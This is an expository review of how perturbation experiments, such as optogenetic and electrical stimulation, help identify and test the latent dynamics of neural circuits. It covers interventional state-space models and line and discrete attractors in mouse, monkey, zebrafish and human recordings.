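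If a latent variable is 100 times slower, an experimenter must record 10,000 times as many neurons to predict where it will go next with the same accuracy. Dinc and colleagues contrast this with decoding the variable's current value, for which a few thousand neurons may be nearly optimal. An experimenter may therefore be able to read a slow variable accurately from far fewer neurons than they need to predict it. The exact scaling comes from a simplified model with one latent variable, and the error falls faster once the experimenter records most of the network.

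Unrecorded neurons also act as unknown inputs. Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2025), in *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, describe a model in which inferred inputs alone account for a memory. These inputs move the activity to the right place at every moment, so the model needs no attractors. If the inputs are unknown, recordings alone can't distinguish this model from one in which the circuit maintains the memory itself.

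### How a hard intervention removes the ambiguity

A *state-space model* describes recordings using one rule for how a few latent variables change and another for how they produce the recorded activity. Nejatbakhsh and Wang (2025), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Interventional State Space Models*, added the experimenter's interventions to this kind of model and proved that they can make its latent variables identifiable. Their proof covered linear dynamics. Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, extended it to nonlinear dynamics, which can have more than one attractor. Their model is

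x(t + 1) = m(t) ⊙ g(x(t)) + B u(t) + ε(t)

y(t) ~ P(y(t) | f(x(t)))

The list x contains the latent variables, g determines how they evolve on their own, and ε is random noise. The list u gives the strength of stimulation through each channel, and B determines which latent variables each channel drives. The function f turns the latent variables into noise-free activity, and P describes how measurement noise turns this activity into the recording y.

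The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. The list m has a 0 for each latent variable that the stimulation drives and a 1 for each of the others. A driven variable's next value therefore depends only on the stimulation and noise. This is a *hard intervention*, equivalent to do(B = 0) in the two-area example. An ordinary push would leave every entry of m at 1 and add to the value the variable would otherwise have taken next.

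A small example shows the ambiguity that hard interventions remove. Suppose two latent variables don't affect each other:

x₁(t + 1) = 0.9 x₁(t) + ε₁

x₂(t + 1) = 0.5 x₂(t) + ε₂

The noise terms are independent, Gaussian and equally strong. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees and describe the same states with v₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2. Substituting gives

v₁(t + 1) = 0.7 v₁(t) + 0.2 v₂(t) + noise

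v₂(t + 1) = 0.2 v₁(t) + 0.7 v₂(t) + noise

The second model contains two variables that excite each other. Rotation does not change the distribution of Gaussian noise that is equally strong in every direction, so if f is changed to match, both models produce exactly the same recordings. An analyst could not tell from these recordings whether the circuit contains two independent processes or two interacting ones.

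An ordinary push would not settle the question. A push on x₁ is also a push on v₁ and v₂ together, and both models can describe it. But suppose the experimenter uses a hard intervention to set x₁ to 3. Its old value no longer matters, while x₂ continues to follow its own past. The new values of v₁ and v₂ are then

v₁(t + 1) = (3 + 0.5 x₂(t))/√2 + noise

v₂(t + 1) = (3 − 0.5 x₂(t))/√2 + noise

Both still depend on the past through x₂. The second model can cut off v₁, v₂, both or neither, but none of these choices gives this result. Only a model with x₁ as one of its variables does.

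The general proof uses the same idea. Suppose a rival model has latent variables x̂ = Mx + c, where M is a table of weights and c is a list of constants. If both models fit the recordings with and without stimulation, then

(m_j − m̂_i) M_ij = 0

where m̂ is the rival model's version of m. If a stimulation drives the true variable j but not the rival's variable i, or the reverse, the bracket is not zero, so M_ij must be. Each such stimulation therefore stops certain variables from mixing. With enough different stimulations, every rival variable must correspond to exactly one true variable.

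### What the proof assumes

Different latent states must produce different noise-free activity, or the recordings cannot distinguish them. The mapping from latent states to activity and its inverse must also be smooth. Measurement noise may blur the activity, but different distributions of noise-free activity must still produce different distributions of recordings. Gaussian noise and the Poisson distribution, a common model of spike counts, both satisfy this condition.

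The next latent state must depend only on the present one, any stimulation, and Gaussian noise that can push it in every direction. An unrecorded area with its own memory would break this condition unless the latent variables included that memory and the recorded activity reflected it. Near at least one state, the rule g must not erase any small difference between states in a single step. The proof also requires that the latent variables can reach any combination of values, both with and without stimulation.

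The stimulation must be known and independent of the latent state and the noise. For any two latent variables, some stimulation must drive exactly one of them. This doesn't require a separate channel for each variable. With four latent variables, two stimulation patterns are enough if one drives variables 1 and 2 and the other drives variables 1 and 3, because no two variables are then driven by the same set of patterns.

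If all these conditions hold, the data determine the latent variables except for their order, scale and zero point. These differences are harmless, like listing rooms in a different order or measuring their temperature in Fahrenheit. The model should also predict the effects of untried combinations of interventions.

The theorem assumes unlimited data. With finite data, the model is reliable only near states that the training trials visited, and the data determine B only for the stimulations used. Fitting can also fail even when the theorem's conditions hold. In one simulation, Tolle and colleagues forced small entries of B to zero during training, so that each channel drove few variables. The correlation between the recovered and true latent variables was 0.97 with this step and 0.74 without it.

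### Three accounts of a decision

Tolle and colleagues tested the method on three simulated accounts of how a circuit makes a decision. In the first, activity always decays to a single resting state, so the decision must come from the circuit's inputs. In the second, the circuit has a line of stable states and keeps a running total of the evidence. In the third, it has two stable states, one for each choice. The three systems can produce trajectories that look the same in recordings.

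Setting a latent variable to 1 would distinguish the three systems. With the numbers Tolle and colleagues used, the variable would decay towards zero in the first system, falling to 37% of its value in one or two seconds. In the second, it would stay at 1, on the line of stable states. In the third, it would move to a well at about 1.85.

They simulated 40 training trials of 20 seconds for each system, with hard interventions at random times, and fitted linear and nonlinear models. The nonlinear model recovered all three patterns of motion. The linear model recovered the first two, but in the third it merged the two wells into a single resting state. Interventions can't compensate for a model that can't represent the true dynamics. In a separate two-well example, a flexible model fitted without interventions also failed to recover the transitions between the wells.

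This test favours the method. The simulated recordings contained no measurement noise, and the interventions were perfectly hard. For each system, Tolle and colleagues also displayed whichever of ten fits best matched the true dynamics. An experimenter studying a brain would have to choose a fit without knowing those dynamics. However, the nonlinear model also did significantly better across all ten fits to the two-well system.

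### Reconstruction and rollout

When the right answer is unknown, choosing a model requires a good measure of success. Researchers often use *reconstruction*, in which the model receives a whole recording, infers the latent variables at each moment, and converts them back into activity. In a *rollout*, the model receives only the starting state and any later stimulation, and generates the rest of the trajectory.

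A model can reconstruct a recording well even if g, its rule for the dynamics, is wrong. In the extreme case, the fitting procedure infers the latent state from the recording at every time step, so g contributes nothing to the reconstruction. A rollout uses g to compute each state from the previous one, so the errors from g accumulate.

When Tolle and colleagues compared many fits to the two-well system, reconstruction was almost perfect even for models that had failed to recover the latent variables, but rollout accuracy closely followed the accuracy of the latent variables. Versteeg and colleagues also report that models with features absent from the true system often reconstruct new trials better than models without them.

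Without input, rollouts of the systems with b = 1 and b = 3 are identical, so testing the gain requires rollouts with pulses. Near a threshold, noise can also send two runs of the same system into different wells. García Alanis and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the whole distribution of responses to new inputs, as well as individual trajectories and the structure of the dynamics.

Recovering the right variables is not enough either. Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, tested this on the standard equations for a nerve impulse, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. The equations describe a cell's voltage and three hidden variables, n, m and h, that control the flow of ions through its membrane. Each hidden variable, here called s, follows

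ds/dt = (s_∞(V) − s) / τ_s(V)

where the voltage V determines both the target value s_∞ and the time constant τ_s.

Zang and colleagues trained models on simulated currents and voltages, but not on the hidden variables n, m and h. They then fitted a map from each model's latent variables and the voltage to these hidden variables. For models with three latent variables, the map recovered m with an R² above 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. But when they used the models' dynamics to calculate how fast m should change, the R² was only 0.27. It was 0.30 with five latent variables and 0.11 with six.

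The first score looks better than it is because the voltage alone predicted m with an R² of 0.976. The short time constant of m also magnifies errors. In the equation, an error of 0.01 in a hidden variable changes its rate by 0.01/τ_s, which is 0.002 per millisecond if τ_s is 5 milliseconds but 0.1 per millisecond if τ_s is 0.1 milliseconds. The map can also match the values of m without matching how they change, which adds further error. Zang and colleagues checked their method on transformed versions of the true variables and got scores of 0.995 and 0.970, so the method does not cause the gap.

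They also compared two models built by searching for explicit equations, only one of which included the experimenter's input. Both recovered the hidden variables about equally well under new stimulation protocols, with an R² of about 0.74. They then tested how well each model predicted the rates of change under voltage clamp, a hard intervention in which the experimenter holds the voltage at chosen values. The model with the input had an R² of 0.63, and the model without it had −0.12, which is worse than predicting the average.

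### Stimulation in a monkey and a patient

Nejatbakhsh and Wang report that their linear model outperformed a standard state-space model both on recordings from mouse cortex during stimulation with light and on recordings from macaque prefrontal cortex during electrical stimulation.

Tolle and colleagues compared linear and nonlinear interventional models on 96-electrode recordings from one resting macaque. The 14 sessions included 685 trials with stimulation at one of 12 sites and 686 without it. For rollouts, the models inferred the starting state only from activity before the stimulation. The nonlinear model predicted responses to stimulation significantly better than the linear one, but the two did not differ significantly on trials without stimulation. Those trials alone would have given little reason to prefer the nonlinear model for rollouts.

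The second dataset came from a person with epilepsy who had electrodes implanted in the brain. It contained 423 single pulses at 50 sites, recorded through 99 channels. On new trials at familiar sites, the linear and nonlinear models reconstructed the activity equally well, but the nonlinear model gave better rollouts.

Tolle and colleagues also left one site in the hippocampus out of the training data. To predict its effects, they trained part of the model to calculate each site's entries in B from its position in the brain. Over ten trials at that site, predicted and recorded activity correlated at 0.71 on average for the nonlinear model and 0.37 for the linear one.

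The new site was only 3.5 millimetres from one in the training data, so the model may have succeeded by treating it much like its neighbour. A good baseline would be the average response to stimulation at the nearest site in the training data. The result comes from one site in one patient, and Tolle and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because the data determine B only at sites that the experimenters stimulated.

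The theorem may not apply fully to the familiar sites either. Tolle and colleagues used the fitted B to estimate the share of latent-variable pairs that at least one channel drove separately. The theorem requires this of every pair, but the estimate was 93% for the macaque and only 44% for the patient. These estimates come from the models, so they can't confirm that the condition holds in the brain. The patient's model may still predict responses well, but its individual latent variables probably have no unique meaning.

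It is also unclear whether electrical stimulation is a hard intervention, because a current may add to a neuron's activity without erasing the influence of its past. To study this, Tolle and colleagues simulated interventions ranging from an ordinary push to a complete reset. Their model recovered the latent variables of the two-well system almost perfectly after complete resets (correlation 0.98), gradually less well as the interventions became softer, and poorly with ordinary pushes.

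They compared it with a more general model that could represent every type of intervention in the simulation. That model never achieved near-perfect recovery of the latent variables, even though its form was always correct, because it could also represent too many alternatives that fitted the same data.

### Which pulses to deliver

Typical stimulation experiments use a few channels and repeat the same pulse at regular intervals. Tolle and colleagues used the two-well system to look for a better design. As they increased the number of pulses in the training data from zero to about 600, recovery of the latent variables rose from near chance to nearly perfect.

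They then kept the number of pulses the same and varied their strength and timing. Varying the strength helped most, and irregular timing gave a smaller improvement. Identical pulses at regular intervals worked worst. The same trends appeared in the systems with a single resting state and in those with a line of stable states.

It makes sense that varying the pulse strength helps with hard interventions, because a pulse of fixed strength always sets a variable to nearly the same value. In the two-well system, repeatedly setting the variable to 2 would show how it returns to the well at 1.85, but little about the region around zero, where the outcome changes from one well to the other. Irregular timing probably helps because pulses then arrive at different stages of the return to rest.

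The most informative perturbation strength also depends on the models being compared. For the systems with gains of 1 and 3, a sustained input of 0.1 leaves both in the left well, and one of 0.5 moves both to the right well. Only inputs between about 0.13 and 0.385 leave them in different wells. Comparing their final states after a stronger input would therefore be a poor test, although their response speeds would still differ.

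### Which neurons to stimulate

An experimenter who can aim light at individual neurons has far more possible targets than there is time to test. *Active learning of neural population dynamics using two-photon holographic optogenetics* (Wagenmaker, Mi and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to choose targets using the results of earlier trials, an approach called active learning.

Wagenmaker and colleagues used recordings of 500 to 700 neurons at a time in mouse motor cortex. In each session of about 25 minutes, the experimenters delivered roughly 2,000 light pulses, each aimed at one of 100 groups of 10 to 20 randomly chosen neurons. Wagenmaker and colleagues described the effects with a matrix H. If the vector u lists the light on each neuron, Hu gives each neuron's total response over time.

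For 600 neurons, H has 360,000 entries. The activity in these recordings appeared to follow far fewer dimensions, so Wagenmaker and colleagues assumed that H was approximately low-rank. If its rank is 15, then 17,775 numbers determine it. Most directions of stimulation also evoke no response under this assumption. In the simplest case, H has rank one and entries H_ij = m_i n_j, and the response of neuron i is

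m_i Σ_j n_j u_j

A light pattern at right angles to n has no effect, just as a push at right angles to the encoding weights fades without changing the latent variable. Once the experimenter knows n, testing more of these patterns is pointless.

Because n is unknown at the start, the method alternates between estimating H and choosing new stimuli. Half of the stimuli target the directions that currently seem most effective, and half cover all directions in case the estimate is wrong. For 600 neurons and a rank of 15, the theoretical error weights uncertainty along the effective directions 39 times as heavily as uncertainty over all directions. Wagenmaker and colleagues still found that an even split worked best, because early estimates of the effective directions are unreliable.

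The researchers first tested the method on linear models fitted to the mouse data. In several of these simulations, it needed only half to two-thirds as many trials as random or evenly spread stimulation to reach the same accuracy. They then tested it on the recordings by using it to choose the order of trials that the experimenters had already collected. When predicting responses to 20 unseen groups of targets, it needed half as many trials as random ordering in the best cases and did no better in the worst.

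The second test probably understates the possible benefit, since the method could choose only among patterns that the experimenters had already used. But nobody had run the method during an experiment, where the computer must choose each target before the next trial. The method also assumes linear dynamics. That assumption suited the mouse recordings, where linear models predicted activity better than a nonlinear recurrent network did. However, a linear model would miss a second well.

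Later work has moved towards nonlinear systems. Tolle and colleagues' experiments show which general features of a protocol help, but their method doesn't choose the next pulse. Zang and colleagues chose new protocols for their nerve-cell models by using two trained models to score a list of candidate voltage sequences. A sequence scored higher if a small change in any latent variable would noticeably change the predicted current, and if the two models made different predictions. They used these scores to add three protocols to their data. The scoring required only the models' predictions, so an experimenter could use it without knowing the hidden variables.

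Faster fitting could make such choices practical during an experiment. *CORNN* estimates that its method could fit a network to a half-hour recording of 3,000 to 4,000 neurons in less than a minute. It also estimates that a computer could then record activity, simulate possible responses, and aim the light in under 100 milliseconds.

Light that depends on current activity creates a new problem for identification, however, because the proof for interventional state-space models requires stimulation that is independent of the latent state. If the computer delivers a pulse only when activity is already close to switching, an analyst may credit the pulse with a switch that would have happened anyway. Using earlier trials to choose targets and randomising the exact time of each pulse should largely avoid this.

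## Do living circuits move as the fitted dynamics predict?

A model can predict an animal's behaviour correctly for the wrong reasons, and the experiments on mouse licking could not rule this out. Recording neurons during or after a perturbation is a stricter check, because the experimenter can compare the full trajectory of their activity with the model's prediction. Most tests of this kind concern circuits that hold a value for seconds or minutes. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2022) reviews how attractors could let circuits do this even though each neuron's own activity fades quickly.

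### What a line attractor predicts

A *line attractor* is a continuous row of stable states. A circuit with one can hold any value within a range, whereas the hand-built memory network can hold only two. Suppose x₁ is the position along the line and x₂ the distance from it:

dx₁/dt = −x₁/τ₁ + u₁

dx₂/dt = −x₂/τ₂ + u₂

On a perfect line, τ₁ is infinite and x₁ never fades. Brain circuits only approximate this, so suppose τ₁ is 100 seconds, τ₂ is 5 seconds, and an experimenter gives a pulse that adds 1 every 20 seconds. If the pulses act on x₁, it is 0.82 twenty seconds after the first pulse, 1.49 after the second and 2.04 after the third. If they act on x₂, only about 0.02 of each pulse is left after 20 seconds, so nothing builds up. Pushing x₂ when x₁ is 2 should move activity off the line, after which it should return to the line with x₁ still close to 2, rather than to zero.

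The hand-built network has discrete attractors, so it ends at one of its two stable values whatever the exact size of the push, whereas a line attractor keeps the size of the push in memory.

Three of the studies below, all on the hypothalamus, did not fit neural networks. They fitted *recurrent switching linear dynamical systems*, which have a few latent variables x and several sets of fixed weights:

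x(t) = A_z x(t − 1) + b_z + noise

y(t) = C x(t) + d + noise

Here z is the set in use, and the chance of switching to another set depends on x. C and d convert the latent variables into recorded activity y. The model doesn't represent connections between neurons, so it can't identify the wiring behind the dynamics. But the weights A_z are a hypothesis about how the circuit's next state depends on its present one, and an experimenter can test it as they would a fitted network, by changing the present state and observing what follows.

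Each time constant comes from an eigenvalue λ of A_z, the factor by which activity along one direction shrinks at each step:

τ = 1/|ln |λ||

With ten steps per second, a λ of 0.999 gives a time constant of about 100 seconds, 0.998 gives about 50 seconds, and 1 gives a perfect line attractor. A tiny error in weights estimated from ordinary recordings can therefore greatly change the predicted persistence, which is a good reason to measure persistence by perturbing the circuit.

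### A line inferred from fights

Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023), in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, reanalysed recordings of neurons in the VMHvl, a part of the hypothalamus, from male mice that met an intruder. Stimulating these neurons makes mice attack, yet few of them are active specifically during attacks. The recordings used calcium imaging, in which a protein inside each neuron glows more brightly when the neuron fires.

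The models for six mice had seven or eight latent variables, one of which had a time constant of over 100 seconds. About 20% of the neurons contributed to it. On a scale from 0 to 1, this slow variable averaged 0.30 while the mice sniffed the intruder, 0.66 while they mounted it to show dominance and 0.82 while they attacked. Mice with a longer time constant spent more of their time attacking (r² = 0.77 across 14 mice).

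Nair and colleagues had no neural perturbations to analyse, so they used trials in which the experimenters removed one intruder and introduced another 30 to 60 seconds later. The second intruder pushed activity away from the line, and the activity then returned to almost the same point. A line attractor predicts this return, but the sights and smells of the new intruder could also have restored the activity. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that only perturbing the neurons could settle whether the VMHvl produces these dynamics or receives them from elsewhere.

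Slow calcium signals are a less likely explanation. The researchers applied the same method to calcium recordings from the medial preoptic area, a nearby region involved in mating, and found fast dynamics and no line.

### Stimulating five chosen neurons

An experimenter has to hold a mouse's head still to aim a laser at single neurons, and a mouse held this way cannot fight. In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) instead let mice watch others fight, which also activates the VMHvl. In freely moving mice, about 70% of the neurons that contributed to the slow variable were the same during fighting and watching.

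They fitted a model with one slow and one fast variable to the neural activity of each of nine head-restrained mice as it watched a fight. They then removed the fighting mice and used light to stimulate five neurons at a time, for two seconds every 20 seconds. They chose neurons with large weights in C for one of the two variables, and replaced any that did not respond to the light.

This choice did not guarantee the result. The weights in C, like embedding weights, describe how strongly each neuron follows a latent variable, not how strongly it influences one. If the five neurons had only followed the slow variable, the light should not have affected the rest of the population.

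In eight mice, stimulating the slow variable's neurons raised activity along that variable. Activity then declined slowly, but it was still above its starting level when the next pulse raised it further. The build-up levelled off after the third pulse, so activity along the variable seems to have an upper limit. The fitted model also built up activity when given the same pulses, and its predictions accounted for about 85% of the variance in the recorded responses.

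For comparison, the researchers stimulated the fast variable's neurons in seven mice, and the response faded to baseline before the next pulse. They also moved activity along the line by stimulating the slow variable's neurons, then stimulated the fast variable's neurons. Activity left the line and returned to its new position, not to the original baseline. Stimulating random neurons with little weight on either variable had no effect along either one.

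Stray light could have made the effect look more widespread than it was. Vinograd and colleagues found that light could accidentally activate neurons within about 15 micrometres of a target, so they repeated the analysis excluding the targets and all neurons within 50 micrometres of them. The slow variable still built up in the remaining neurons.

A more direct check is possible when some neurons lack the light-sensitive protein. Oldenburg, Hendricks and colleagues (2024), in *The logic of recurrent circuits in the primary visual cortex*, stimulated 160 groups of ten neurons in the visual cortex of 13 mice. Outside the zone that stray light could reach, neurons with and without the protein responded alike, so their responses must have come through the circuit. Neurons within 30 micrometres of a target became more active on average, but the population as a whole became less active. This suggests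 that stimulating a few excitatory cells does not automatically produce the build-up seen in the hypothalamus.

### What keeps the activity going?

A slowly fading sensor, which could make brief activity look persistent, is an unlikely explanation for these results. The same sensor recorded both sets of neurons, and only one set built up activity. The researchers also compared the two sets in mice that were alone in their cages and detected no difference in how quickly spontaneous calcium signals decayed.

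It also counts somewhat against the idea that each of the slow variable's neurons stays active by itself after any input. Better evidence comes from stimulating 25 of these neurons one at a time. Activity rose and stayed up for many seconds in other neurons that contributed to the slow variable, but hardly changed in those that contributed to the fast one. About 36% of the pairs tested within the slow group showed a stronger influence than any pair from the slow group to the fast group. In eight mice, the strength of these influences also predicted the time constant of the model fitted to activity recorded while the mouse watched a fight (r² = 0.87). However, an influence that lasts many seconds could come from feedback among the neurons or from a slow chemical signal that outlasts the spikes.

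Simulations by Vinograd and colleagues point to a combination of the two. In an excitatory network, the time constant of the whole network is approximately

τ_n = τ_s / |1 − λ|

where τ_s is the time constant of the synapses and λ, the largest eigenvalue of the connection weights, measures the strength of feedback. To reach 100 seconds with synapses that last 0.1 seconds, λ must be 0.999. Strengthening the connections by 1% then causes runaway activity, and weakening them by 1% cuts the time constant to about 9 seconds. With synapses that last 20 seconds, λ need only be 0.8, and a 1% increase changes the time constant from 100 to 104 seconds.

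In the simulations, only networks with slow synapses matched both the persistence and the density of influences that the researchers had measured. Neuropeptides could supply the slow signal because they act for much longer than ordinary transmitters. The researchers cite separate evidence that the line depends on receptors for oxytocin or vasopressin. The stimulation experiment did not measure how long the synapses act.

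A loop through another brain region could also explain the results. Removing the other mice took away the original sensory input, but the stimulated neurons might have excited a second region that kept exciting them. Silencing the candidate regions during the 20-second intervals would test this.

The stimulation did not visibly change the mice's behavior, either. The experiment supports the predicted dynamics, but the evidence that the slow variable sets a mouse's level of aggression is still mostly correlational.

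### Inhibition during mating

*Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* (Liu, Nair and colleagues, 2024) studied VMHvl neurons that control sexual receptivity in female mice. In 15 freely moving females, the slowest latent variable had an average time constant of 111 seconds, compared with 25 seconds for the next slowest. The slowest variable rose over successive bouts of mating.

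In three of the mice, the researchers inhibited the VMHvl with light for 10 seconds at a time, up to three times during mating. Activity left the line while the light was on and afterwards returned to the nearest point on it. This happened at several positions along the line. The model's simulations predicted how activity would return, even though the researchers had fitted the model without data from the periods of light or the 20 seconds after each one.

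This is a fair but small test of the dynamics near the line. It may also be easier than a full rollout. For ordinary recordings, Liu and colleagues define forward simulation as predicting a short interval from the observed state, then starting again from the next observed state. If they forecast the recovery the same way, errors had little time to accumulate.

The light also reached many neurons at once, so the researchers could not choose the direction of the push as Vinograd and colleagues did. If firing in these neurons were all that held the value, ten seconds of strong inhibition should have erased much of it. To the extent that activity returned to its earlier position, something else must have preserved the value, such as neurons that kept firing, slow chemical signals or continuing input from the male.

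Liu and colleagues tested the male's contribution separately. They used light to activate neurons in the male's hypothalamus, which made him stop mating and keep his distance for one to five minutes. Natural pauses averaged 14 seconds. In four females, the slow variable stayed high for minutes without contact. The male's smell could have contributed, since he was still in the cage, but activity in individual neurons was less persistent when the female could smell him through a perforated barrier than when the two could mate freely.

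Here too, the sensor is an unlikely cause. The researchers recorded the same neurons with the same sensor on different days in four females. The slowest time constant was about 3.7 times the next slowest on days when the females were receptive, and the two were almost equal on other days.

The studies by Nair, Vinograd, Liu and their colleagues come from one laboratory and rely on one type of model. Liu and colleagues also fitted a recurrent neural network to their recordings and found a similar row of slow states, so the row is less likely to be an artefact of the switching model. But both models could be wrong in the same way if the recordings omit an important input.

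### Many models of one eye-movement circuit

*Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator* (Gonçalves, Arrenberg and colleagues, 2014) used perturbations to choose between models that all fitted normal activity. The oculomotor integrator is a group of neurons in the hindbrain that holds the eyes in place between quick movements. It has a left and a right half, each of which fires more when the eyes look towards its own side.

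A simplified linear version shows why normal activity can't determine the wiring. Let X_L and X_R be the activity of the two halves. Each half excites itself with strength a, inhibits the other with strength c, and receives a constant input h:

τ dX_R/dt = −X_R + aX_R − cX_L + h

τ dX_L/dt = −X_L + aX_L − cX_R + h

If a + c = 1 and h = cS, every state in which X_L and X_R add up to S is stable. These states form a line, and each one corresponds to an eye position. Now let e = X_L + X_R − S, which is zero on the line. Adding the two equations gives

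τ de/dt = −2c e

If c is 0.5, a push off the line fades with time constant τ. If c is 0.05, the push takes ten times as long to fade, and if c is zero, it never fades. While the eyes are still, e is zero and all these circuits look the same.

The full models are nonlinear, so the direction in which activity returns can also depend on where the eyes are looking. Gonçalves and colleagues focused on a model that explained earlier experiments in which drugs silenced one half of the goldfish integrator. It predicts that if the eyes are looking left, briefly inhibiting the left half will move them to the right, and exciting it will move them further left. If the eyes are looking right, neither should have much effect.

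The researchers tested this in zebrafish larvae, using light to inhibit one half for 200 milliseconds or excite it for 100 milliseconds. They compared eye position just before the light with eye position one second after it began. The eyes moved largely as the model predicted in 24 recordings with inhibition but not in 19 with excitation, so the researchers would have kept the wrong model if they had tested only inhibition. Exciting the left half hardly moved the eyes when they were looking left, but moved them back towards the centre when they were looking right.

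They proposed a new model in which each half mainly excites itself, inhibition between the halves is weak, and disturbances tend to bring the eyes back to the centre. Because they built the model to match these results, its fit is weaker support than a successful prediction would be. The model also doesn't cover strong excitation, which moved the eyes towards the centre even when they were looking towards the stimulated side.

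The light might also have reached neurons that send input to the integrator. Gonçalves and colleagues simulated four ways this could happen, with the stray stimulation half as strong as the intended stimulation. Only the new model reproduced the results. Stimulating motor neurons directly should have moved the eyes only while the light was on, but the eyes stayed in their new position after it went off.

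Other explanations are possible. The experimenters measured the eyes and not the neurons during these tests, so slow muscles could account for some of the gradual movement. Individual neurons may also help hold the position. When earlier experiments disrupted connections on one side, activity still took more than a second to drift away, which is long for neurons without feedback.

### A prediction of no lasting effect

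In *Cell-type-specific population dynamics of diverse reward computations* (2022), Sylwestrak, Jo and colleagues found that one type of neuron in the habenula, a small structure deep in the brain, became more active over a session as mice collected rewards. They fitted a recurrent neural network to calcium recordings from these cells, and the trained network contained a line attractor. A network fitted to a neighbouring cell type had a single resting state.

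If the line is real, an input should have a lasting effect only to the extent that it lies along the network's selection vector, as in the work of Mante and colleagues. The researchers used light to stimulate the cell type as a whole. The amount of light-sensitive protein varied randomly from cell to cell, so the light pushed the network's activity in an arbitrary direction. In a space with many dimensions, such a direction is almost certainly nearly perpendicular to the selection vector, so the effect should fade.

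The effect of the light faded, and many neurons took seconds to return to baseline. Rewarded trials added to the slow rise across the session, but trials with light did not. The experimenters recorded this test with electrodes, so the slow return cannot be an artifact of a calcium sensor.

But a circuit with a single resting state would also recover from the push. The rise across trials would also look the same if another region added up the rewards and sent the total to the habenula. The hypothalamus experiments are stronger in this respect because they include a push whose effect should last. Sylwestrak and colleagues suggest the missing experiment, which is to stimulate individually chosen cells in a pattern that matches the selection vector.

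They also used the network to predict how fast activity would rise if mice received a reward on 50%, 80% or 100% of trials. Activity in freely moving mice rose faster at higher probabilities, as predicted. This supports the model's account of how activity responds to rewards, but it doesn't show where the adding up takes place, because changing the rewards changes the input. The researchers note that stronger synapses or more excitable cells could also store the history of rewards without a line attractor.

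### Two end points in frontal cortex

The Simons Foundation's *How the Brain Holds On to Working Memory* (2019) describes work by Inagaki, Svoboda and colleagues on mice that only had to remember one of two choices, a planned lick to the left or right, while they waited to make it. An input to a neuron usually affects its output for only about 20 milliseconds, but neurons in the anterior lateral motor cortex stay active throughout a delay of seconds.

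Neural activity also ramps up during the delay. The review *Embodied sensorimotor control* gives three possible explanations. The activity could be moving along a continuous attractor, settling into a discrete one, or following a discrete attractor that an outside input shifts as the delay goes on.

Inagaki and colleagues used light to disturb the activity during the delay. If the ramp were movement along a line, a push towards the other choice should have left the activity displaced by a corresponding amount. Instead, the activity either quickly returned to the level for the original choice or switched fully to the other side. The review takes these two results together as evidence for the third explanation.

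The experiment is good evidence for two end points, but it doesn't locate the mechanism that maintains them. Inputs from outside the area could restore the activity. After light silences this area in one hemisphere, activity there recovers its preference for one choice, but it doesn't when both hemispheres are silenced, so the intact side may supply the missing information. The review *Light Up the Brain* also describes experiments in which silencing the thalamus during the delay almost abolished firing in this cortical area, and silencing the cortical area greatly reduced firing in the thalamus. The attractor may therefore depend on the loop between the two regions.

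*Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* offers a different explanation for the recovery. In its model, a loop through the thalamus steers cortical activity towards the state needed for the next movement. The loop corrects errors only in directions that would affect the movement, so activity recovers selectively after a disturbance, as it does in mice. The occasional switches seem to fit discrete attractors better, because a controller with a fixed target should correct large errors as well as small ones. However, a controller could also produce a switch if the disturbance changed its target.

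### Pushing motor cortex during a reach

During a reach, activity in the motor cortex keeps changing instead of holding a value. In *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation*, O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues (2022) used light and electric current to disturb this activity in monkeys, and compared the responses with a model of excitatory and inhibitory neurons. According to the summary of a Sainsbury Wellcome Centre talk on the work, stimulation affected behaviour only to the extent that it changed activity within a particular subspace, a limited set of directions in the space of states.

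The same work found that this subspace avoids the strong amplification that cortical circuits can produce. A two-variable example shows the danger:

dx/dt = −x + 5y

dy/dt = −y

A push that adds 1 to x fades, but one that adds 1 to y makes x grow to about 1.8 before both fade, even though the circuit is stable. Small disturbances of y could therefore disrupt a movement that depended on x. Motor cortex seems to keep movement-related activity in directions that such disturbances barely affect.

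Light and electric current may not be interchangeable in these tests. In a linear model, an added input moves every state by the same amount, so the distance between any two states stays the same. *Electrical but not optogenetic stimulation drives nonlinear contraction of neural states* (2022), a conference paper from the same group, reports that electrical stimulation instead brought different states closer together. A complete reset, like the hard interventions that Tolle and colleagues assume, would bring them all to the same point. Electrical stimulation may therefore be something between an added input and a reset, and a model that treats it as either could predict the wrong trajectory even if it describes the undisturbed circuit correctly.
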